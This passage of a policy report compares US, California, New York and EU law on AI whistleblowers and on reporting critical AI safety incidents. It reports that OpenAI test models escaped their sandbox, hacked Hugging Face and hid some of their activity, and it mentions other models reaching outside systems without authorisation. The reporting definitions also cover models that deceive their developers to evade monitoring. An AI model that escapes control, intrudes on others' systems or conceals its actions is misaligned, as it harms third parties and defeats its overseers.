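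This approach suits AI risks better than a threshold based on a fixed number of deaths, because an employee can argue that a danger is serious enough to qualify despite its low probability. It would still be hard for an employee to show that a distant or speculative danger meets the standard.

Tech Policy Press writes that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which contains this standard, covers only government employees. However, two other statutes apply similar wording to private companies with federal contracts or grants. The one for defence contractors lists public danger in a separate paragraph that does not mention a contract. If the chatbot's developer had a defence contract, the tester in the lawful version could argue that this paragraph applies even though the government never bought the chatbot. The company would answer that a law about contractors covers only their government work.

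In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some defence agreements are "other transactions", which fall outside ordinary procurement law, so a company with such an agreement might also dispute that it is a contractor under the statute.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would strengthen this protection, including when a federal official orders the retaliation. The House passed the bill unanimously on 20 July 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026).

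### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 1792, which would apply a version of the public-danger standard to AI across the private sector. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Chris Coons, said he had long worried that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators and the public do (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025).

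The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It binds anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for work, regardless of computing power or revenue. A nurse at a hospital that uses AI could have a claim, as could an engineer at a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model. The bill does not expressly cover unpaid advisers or job applicants. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports the bill but notes that it covers only employees and contractors.

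The bill defines an **AI violation** as any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The term also covers a failure to "appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if no law is broken and regardless of how many people are at risk. LawAI considers this second category the bill's most important feature because California's general statute lacks it.

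In *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) warn that the bill's wording may require employees to show both that a danger exists and that the company responded badly to it. A tester who tells a manager about a danger right after finding it has not yet seen any failure to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect that first warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm. A court could read the bill more generously, but AIWI and CARMA propose removing the words about the company's response.

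The bill also protects reports of any security lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire "emerging" AI technology. The technology must be at or beyond the state of the art at the time. An employee could report that a leading model's weights were poorly guarded without showing that anyone had tried to steal them or that a law required better protection.

The proposed federal statute defines AI broadly but excludes a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation system. An employer could argue that this exclusion covers an AI feature in ordinary office software, even if the feature has caused serious harm.

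Under the bill, employees can report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to address the problem. The bill does not require them to tell the employer first, although New York law usually does. It does not list journalists as recipients.

**Remedies.** An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Department had not made a final decision within 180 days. A successful employee would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. The bill uses AIR21's burdens of proof, which are much the same as California's.

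The bill gives employees up to six years to sue, but they must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The bill adopts AIR21's procedure for those complaints, which normally sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss the earlier deadline and lose the claim.

Under the federal bill, no agreement could waive these rights or require an employee to arbitrate or mediate before seeking relief. SB 53 has no such rule. The federal bill would probably also stop a company from using a secrecy agreement to defeat a retaliation claim, but it would not penalise the company for asking employees to sign one.

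### The three test cases under the bill

The engineer in the unlawful hiring case would be reporting a violation of Title VII, a federal law. The bill would add double back pay and an easier standard of proof to Title VII's existing protection. If the hiring were lawful, the bill, like the state laws, would protect only a first report made on reasonable suspicion.

The deleted chats are less straightforward because the California Consumer Privacy Act is a state law, and only federal violations count. But the company told users that it had deleted chats it kept, which may be a deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. In 2021 the commission brought a similar case against Everalbum, a photo app company, alleging that it had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and models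 it had developed with users' photos. The engineer could cite that case to show that the belief was reasonable. In the lawful version, the company has been honest with its users and the practice endangers nobody, so the bill would not help.

Whether the chatbot is lawful or unlawful makes almost no difference for the tester, because breaking California's companion-chatbot law is not a federal violation. In both versions, the tester would rely mainly on the danger to public health. The tester would have a strong case if managers had seen repeatable test results and left the product unchanged. If the tester was the first to notice the problem, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

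### The Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, takes most of its whistleblower section from S. 1792, including the remedies and the bar on forced arbitration. But it covers less than S. 1792 because it limits "AI violation" to breaches of federal law and drops the category of security vulnerabilities. It also removes the exclusion for common commercial products, a change that helps employees.

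The public-danger standard may survive through a cross-reference. The draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If the reference works as worded, an AI employee could report such a danger without also showing that the company had failed to respond. An employer could object that those paragraphs protect only government staff. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte supports that objection by describing the section as protecting reports of violations of "federal AI law". According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, Obernolte, a California Republican, also sponsored H.R. 3460, the House version of S. 1792. That bill explicitly covers public dangers.

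The uncertainty matters because the draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists California's frontier safety law among those affected. SB 53's whistleblower section could be suspended too, although an employee could argue that it regulates employment rather than model development. California's and New York's general whistleblower statutes would stay in force, since the draft spares laws of general applicability. If SB 53's section were suspended, a Californian safety researcher who warned of a catastrophic but lawful danger could depend entirely on the disputed cross-reference for protection. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to nationwide standards, which is true for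 this researcher only if the cross-reference covers the warning.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No federal whistleblower law specific to AI was in force in early December 2026. S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it as being there in June 2026.

The bill's best chance of passing was probably as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists amendment 6115, from Grassley and Coons, among more than 230 that senators submitted on 24 June. Tech Policy Press describes its protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792, though it wrongly presents coverage of contractors as an addition. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", meaning it could be considered later but had not been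 adopted.

Congress had still not passed the defence bill on 17 November, when Tiahrt urged it to leave out new AI chip controls (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). The whistleblower amendment would become law only if the final bill included it and the President signed the bill.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework. The official summary in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions federal oversight of frontier AI but not whistleblowers, so it does not show whether the draft's whistleblower section carried over. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor wanted a committee vote in September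 and new language on containing AI systems. LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in committee that month.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text by 14 September. Employees therefore could not tell whether the bill would protect them.

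The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

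## Critical safety incidents that companies must report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. The definition of such an incident matters to employees too, because a company that conceals an event breaks these reporting rules only if the event meets the definition.

### The four kinds of incident

The text of SB 53 that the California Legislature enacted and the New York definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* give companies the same list. A developer must report an incident in which

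- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

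Only the deception clause applies when nobody has been harmed. It does not cover deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", since developers often test whether a model will deceive them. It also excludes minor deceit. If a model hides from engineers that it skipped part of a coding task, the company must report it only if the episode also shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

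The Labor Code definition, which helps to decide who is a covered employee, is slightly broader.

| | SB 53's reporting chapter and the RAISE Act | SB 53's Labor Code chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | All foundation models |
| Theft of weights, or tampering with them | Must cause death or bodily injury | Must cause death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
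| Catastrophic risk that materialises | Must cause harm, which can be property damage above $1 billion | Same |
| Loss of control | Must cause death or bodily injury | Same |
| Deception of the developer | No harm needed | Same |

Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to take $50 million from bank customers. The theft is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code definition, but the company does not have to report it to either state, because nobody was hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report it until somebody was injured.

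Neither statute makes clear whether the clause on catastrophic risk covers harm below the threshold. If a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills ten people, the company could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the term refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Attorney General could answer that the weapon foreseeably endangered many more people and that the ten deaths resulted from that risk.

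New York's original list was broader and included events in which nobody was hurt. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version signed in December 2025 required companies to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. The National Law Review also lists the theft or escape of model weights and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The March 2026 amendments replaced this list with California's.

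### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

California requires a developer to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because reasonable belief is enough in New York, a company there cannot delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation, whereas a company in California might argue that it has not discovered an incident until it has confirmed one.

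If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so a company does not have to report every case in which its product puts someone's life at risk.

The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither statute requires an analysis of the cause or a plan to prevent a repeat. The company may file an amended report if it learns more.

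California, like New York, lets members of the public report incidents through the same mechanism but does not have to review what they send.

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

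The public will see only annual summaries with anonymised, combined figures. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. New York's begin a year later. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved, and the offices may leave out details to prevent this.

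Either state can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule, if there is one at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California would not, so California's emergency office might learn of an incident only from federal officials or the press.

Only the state Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report. The penalties in SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither act sets a civil penalty for breaching it.

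### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The incident was the first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rules, and California concluded that the rules did not apply.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported his statement in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

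These remarks do not go through the four kinds of incident, but what happened at OpenAI clearly did not fit most of them. Nobody is known to have stolen OpenAI's weights. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but no resulting death or injury is known, and no known estimate of the damage is near $1 billion.

It is harder to tell whether the deception clause applies. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reported that outside investigators later found the models had concealed some of their activity, so one could reasonably argue that the models deceived OpenAI outside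 the kind of test the law exempts.

The state would also have had to find that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could point out that the definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one type of conduct, and that a similar attack on a hospital network or a bank could do far more damage. OpenAI could reply that a limited intrusion into one company does not make a loss of more than $1 billion foreseeable. The officials' published remarks do not show whether they considered this argument.

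Before August, an OpenAI employee could reasonably have believed that the company had to report the hack, and section 1102.5 would have protected a complaint to the Attorney General that it had not. Now that a senior official has said no report was due, an employee at another company would find it harder to justify the same belief about a similar event. That employee might do better to report the hack itself as a suspected breach of computer-crime law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act requires intent, which might be hard to prove against a company whose models acted on their own, but the employee would need only reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

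Even if SB 53 had applied, the public might have learned less from it than from OpenAI, because the company's report to the state would have been short and confidential. OpenAI published an account and gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. SB 53 does not require the report to cover either point, though a law could.

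State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but did not regard the work as finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. This is plausible because SB 1047's list of reportable incidents closely resembled the one New York later dropped, and included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls. But SB 1047 also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, so OpenAI could have raised the same objection.

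The conditions about death, injury and catastrophic damage added in the enacted text of SB 53 excluded the Hugging Face hack. A press release on the California State Senate's website had described the incidents the bill would make reportable as including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", which would have seemed to cover the hack.

### The amendments OpenAI requested

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called for changes to SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes two of them. One would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation, and the other would require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI described these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise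 that party's confidential information.

This was a marked change of tone. A year earlier, in a letter on California's approach to AI regulation, OpenAI (2025) had asked readers to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if the state had burdened its aerospace industry with rules that slowed innovation. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company's 2026 statement in Ukrainian translation. In that statement, OpenAI offered to work with the Legislature and the Governor, and said that compatible state laws could become the basis of a national standard while Congress had passed no substantial law.

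OpenAI's wording fits the Hugging Face hack closely, and the word "could" suggests that it would also cover a failed attempt. However, the published accounts describe a duty to monitor models, which does not necessarily include a duty to report what the monitoring finds. Extending the law to unreleased models would not by itself have made the hack reportable either. Incident reports under SB 53 must already state whether the incident involved internal use, so the law covers at least some events before a model's release. The hack fell outside the law because it did not meet the law's harm requirement, and the Legislature would have to add a new kind of critical safety incident to change that.

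The state has taken several other steps since then:

- Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. He can look into possible violations of any state law, including the rest of SB 53.
- On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both.
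- Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
- On 18 November the Governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

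As far as is known, none of these steps changed the four kinds of critical safety incident. The Governor cannot rewrite a statutory definition by order. *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, still said that California needed, among other things, to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not cover the definitions of a critical safety incident or catastrophic risk, although a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

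New York may not need new legislation to require reports of escapes and intrusions that injure nobody. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the two acts, notes that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" when it makes rules. California's agency has no similar general power. A developer might challenge a New York rule of this kind as going beyond the act's definition.

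### The three test cases

None of the three test cases requires a report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if the company has broken another law. The biased hiring model injures nobody, remains under the developer's control and does not deceive the developer. Even if someone stole the deleted chats, the theft would not involve the model's weights.

The case of the chatbot that encourages suicidal users to harm themselves is less clear, because people may die. A single death is enough to require a report if the developer has lost control of the model, but neither law defines "loss of control". A bereaved family might argue that a chatbot is out of control when it fails to follow its suicide-prevention protocol. The more natural reading is that a developer loses control when it can no longer direct, correct or stop a model. On that reading, a company that can still switch off or retrain its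 chatbot has not lost control of it, even though the product is defective.

The operator does have some reporting duties under SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law. As enacted, the law requires annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, including how many times the operator referred users to crisis services. These figures would show how often the protocol worked as intended, but not how often it failed in very long conversations, the problem the tester discovered.

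OpenAI's proposed amendment would not change the result in any of the three cases, because none involves a model getting past another organisation's security.

### Reporting duties with lower thresholds

Many other industries must report events that harm one person, or nobody.

| Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
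| California hospitals | Listed events, such as surgery on the wrong patient | Five days, or 24 hours if the threat is continuing |
| California amusement-ride operators | An injury that needs more than first aid, or a major mechanical failure | Immediately by telephone, and in writing within 24 hours |
| California employers | A worker's death, serious injury or admission to hospital for treatment | Eight hours |
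| Businesses that hold Californians' personal data | Unauthorised acquisition of certain unencrypted data | Generally 30 days |
| Makers and sellers of consumer products | A product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours |

*Health & Safety Code §1279.1*, a summary of the California statute as it stood in 2015, lists a patient's suicide or attempted suicide among the events that a hospital must report. If a patient on a hospital ward attempted suicide after talking to the chatbot, the hospital might have to tell the state within days. SB 53 would not require the chatbot's developer to report the attempt, although the developer may know much more than the hospital about why the chatbot behaved as it did.

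The rule for amusement rides, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires an operator to report a restraint failure that significantly compromises the ride's safety, even if nobody is hurt. The operator does not have to report a foreseeable malfunction that activates a safety system, because the safeguard worked. Applied to AI, the same approach would require a company to report when a model escaped its test environment, but not when the environment stopped it from escaping.

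**Workplaces.** AI companies must follow the same workplace rules as other Californian employers. Los Angeles County's *Reporting of Serious Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) lists an amputation, the loss of an eye and inpatient treatment among the events employers must report to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. According to Seyfarth Shaw, employers must report within eight hours, and the rule covers serious injuries at a workplace even if the work did not cause them. Robert Gruendel warned that a humanoid robot could fracture an employee's skull at Figure AI. If that happened, the company would have to report it, even if only one person was hurt.

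California's data-breach law requires a business to notify residents if an unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of their unencrypted personal information. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must also send a copy of the notice to the Attorney General. After the July hack, this duty could have applied to Hugging Face if the models had taken its users' personal information, but not to OpenAI, whose models broke in. KQED reported at the time that it was unclear whether the models had taken any customer data. The duty would not apply to the deleted chats, because the company that kept them had collected them itself.

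Federal product-safety law requires a company to report a hazard even if no one has been hurt. A manufacturer that is unsure whether it must report can usually investigate for up to ten working days, and it must report within 24 hours of having enough information. If a chatbot app counts as a consumer product, this rule would fit the tester's discovery well, since repeated failures in testing can reveal an unreasonable risk of death.

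### How many recorded incidents would qualify

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, up 56% from 2023. They included cases of deepfake intimate images and a case in which a chatbot allegedly played a part in a teenager's suicide.

Probably none of the 233 incidents would have been a critical safety incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Few if any models had been trained with more than 10^26 computing operations by the end of 2024, so that threshold alone would have excluded nearly all the incidents. It excludes fewer now that developers have trained much larger models, but a false image, a biased decision or a single suicide would still not normally qualify. This is an estimate from the definitions, and a precise figure would require checking every entry against them.

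The database also contains mostly harms that outsiders can see, because it relies largely on news stories and public submissions. If a model deceives its developer, there may be no evidence of it outside the company. The count is therefore good evidence that the laws exclude most publicly known AI harms, but poor evidence about how often models deceive their developers.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of several hacks disclosed in 2026. These include the attack on Hugging Face, incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and a May incident, which Reuters linked to OpenAI, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's first annual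 summary may show how many incident reports the state has reviewed. If the number is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether companies had nothing to report, failed to report, or had incidents that the law does not cover.

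## EU protection for people who report breaches

The European Union protects whistleblowers mainly through the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. It covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection and personal data. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It does not cover a danger that breaches no rule, but it covers conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

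A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve. A worker normally sues a private employer under the national law that implements the Directive. That law may protect more people or more kinds of report than the Directive requires, but not fewer.

### What people can report

The Directive lists ten fields: public procurement, financial services and money laundering, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. Separate clauses add fraud against the EU's finances and breaches of internal-market rules, such as those on competition and state aid.

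An annex lists the laws that count in each of the ten fields, so a field can be narrower than its title suggests. The laws listed under "public health" concern blood, organs, medicines, patients' rights and tobacco, not chatbots that harm their users' mental health.

A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules in a listed field. A report can rest on a reasonable suspicion, and it can concern an attempt to conceal a breach or a breach that is very likely to happen. The former xAI engineer's warning about future lawbreaking might fit this wording better than California's, but only if he could show that a breach of a listed law was very likely.

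To be protected, a person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. A person who meets this test stays protected even if an investigation finds no breach. NEIWA (2026), a network of national whistleblowing authorities, told the European Commission that people often cannot work out whether their concern falls within the fields the Directive lists, and that this can delay or discourage reports.

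### Who has protection

The Directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work, whatever their job. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. The Directive could therefore protect a salesperson or a freelance red-teamer who reports a breach, though neither is a covered employee under SB 53.

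Protection against retaliation extends to people who help with a report, colleagues or relatives who could suffer for it at work, and a business that the whistleblower owns or works for. If a tester at a small evaluation firm reports an AI developer, the developer may not punish the firm by cancelling its contract.

### Where a report can go

A company with 50 or more workers must set up an internal channel for them to report breaches. The company must keep the reporter's identity confidential, acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports. SB 53 requires an internal channel only at large frontier developers and only for covered employees.

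Member states must encourage people to use the internal channel first where it would be effective and carries no risk of retaliation. But workers can go straight to the designated national authority, whereas New York usually requires them to give the employer a chance to correct the problem first. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

Unlike the state and federal laws described so far, the Directive expressly protects some people who go public, including to journalists. A person can do so after reporting to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and receiving no appropriate response in time. They can also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that

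- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or
- a report to the authority would bring a risk of retaliation, or would have little prospect of success because, for example, someone might destroy the evidence.

In their guide to the Directive for the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough to justify going public. But the Directive also requires a report to an authority, unless one of the two exceptions applies. Even if the public is in danger, protection still requires a breach.

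### Retaliation, proof and secrecy agreements

The Directive prohibits retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, poor references, damage to someone's reputation, industry blacklisting and early cancellation of a contract. It also prohibits threats of retaliation. If OpenAI had threatened someone in the EU with cancellation of their equity as a former employee because of a protected report, the threat alone would have been unlawful.

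In court, the whistleblower has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it acted on "duly justified grounds". Under California's general statute, the court presumes retaliation only if the employer acts within 90 days.

No agreement can waive these rights, and an employer cannot use a clause signed before a dispute to force it into arbitration. Reporting information does not violate a confidentiality agreement if the person reasonably believes that disclosing it is necessary to reveal a breach. The same condition applies to disclosing trade secrets. The Directive does not excuse a separate crime committed to obtain the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

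These rules are weaker in practice than on paper. NEIWA reports that courts apply the reversed burden of proof unevenly, that some states limit how long the protection lasts, and that whistleblowers lack effective interim measures, such as immediate suspension of a dismissal. NEIWA represents the authorities that handle such reports, so it is well placed to know, although it does not name the states.

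### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, along with most of the act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, changed neither Article 87 nor that date. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August as the general starting date.

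The amendments did reduce what there is to report for now, because they postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 87 and most other provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
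| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Koivula and Koch give an example of a report that Article 87 now covers. An employee finds that a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the act's category for the most powerful models, has inadequate cybersecurity. The developer is breaching the act even if nobody has stolen the model or been harmed.

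Employees who work on unreleased models have weaker protection. As adopted, the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether employees could report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. SB 53 can give covered employees better protection here, because it also protects warnings of catastrophic danger from unreleased models.

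Article 87 may also take time to work in every country because, as Koivula and Koch warned, member states might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. An employee in a country that had not done so could argue that Article 87 applies anyway, because it is part of a regulation, which binds people without national legislation. The employer could reply that Article 87 merely refers to a directive, which does need national legislation. The employee would be safer with a second ground for the report, such as a breach of data-protection law.

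### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can stay anonymous while reporting in any EU language, attaching documents, and answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A separate form, described in the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires complainants to identify themselves.

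eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* sets out the timetable. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI gave advice on the channel's policies, but wrote that it could not verify these protections in practice.

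For the tool's first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard. The Commission warned that the Directive would not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act before 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that these people could be held liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act as a product-safety law. Some reports also concerned breaches of data-protection or consumer law, which the Directive certainly covered.

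The Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. Since 2 August, it has therefore protected people who report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. AIWI quotes the office as also welcoming information about other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone who reports such an activity knowing it is lawful has confidentiality but no protection under the Directive.

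### Ireland and Germany

By April 2026 all 27 member states had passed whistleblower laws, but none fully complied with the Directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). States differ on anonymous reports because the Directive lets each state decide whether companies and authorities must accept them. NEIWA found practices ranging from a total ban to full acceptance. The Directive still protects people from retaliation if they report anonymously and are later identified.

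The differences in subject matter are more important for AI employees. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022 to implement the Directive, covers failures to comply with nearly any legal obligation. It also covers a danger to the health or safety of "any individual", even if no one has broken a law. This is wider than New York's public-danger standard, since the danger does not have to be substantial or threaten the public. Google, Meta and OpenAI have offices in Dublin, so the Irish act applies to many people who work for AI developers. However, Koivula and Koch noted that in mid-2025 Ireland had not designated a specialist authority to receive disclosures about AI. Workers could instead report to the general Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

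Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 is narrower. It covers crimes, breaches in a list of fields based largely on the Directive's, and offences punishable by a fine if the rule broken protects life, health or workers' rights. It has no separate category for dangers that break no law. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor notes concern about a German ruling that limits protection for reports made outside the company.

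The Commission is now evaluating the Directive. NEIWA wants the minimum standard to cover serious wrongdoing more broadly, including breaches of national law. The EESC, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of the people it consulted consider the scope too narrow on social and workplace issues.

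### The three test cases in the EU

If the three employees worked in an EU member state, the engineer with the biased hiring model would have the most difficult case. Discrimination against job applicants is illegal throughout the EU, but the Directive's annex lists none of the EU's equal-treatment laws. This may be partly because the treaty articles that the European Parliament and Council cited as the Directive's legal basis do not include the ones on which equal-treatment law is based.

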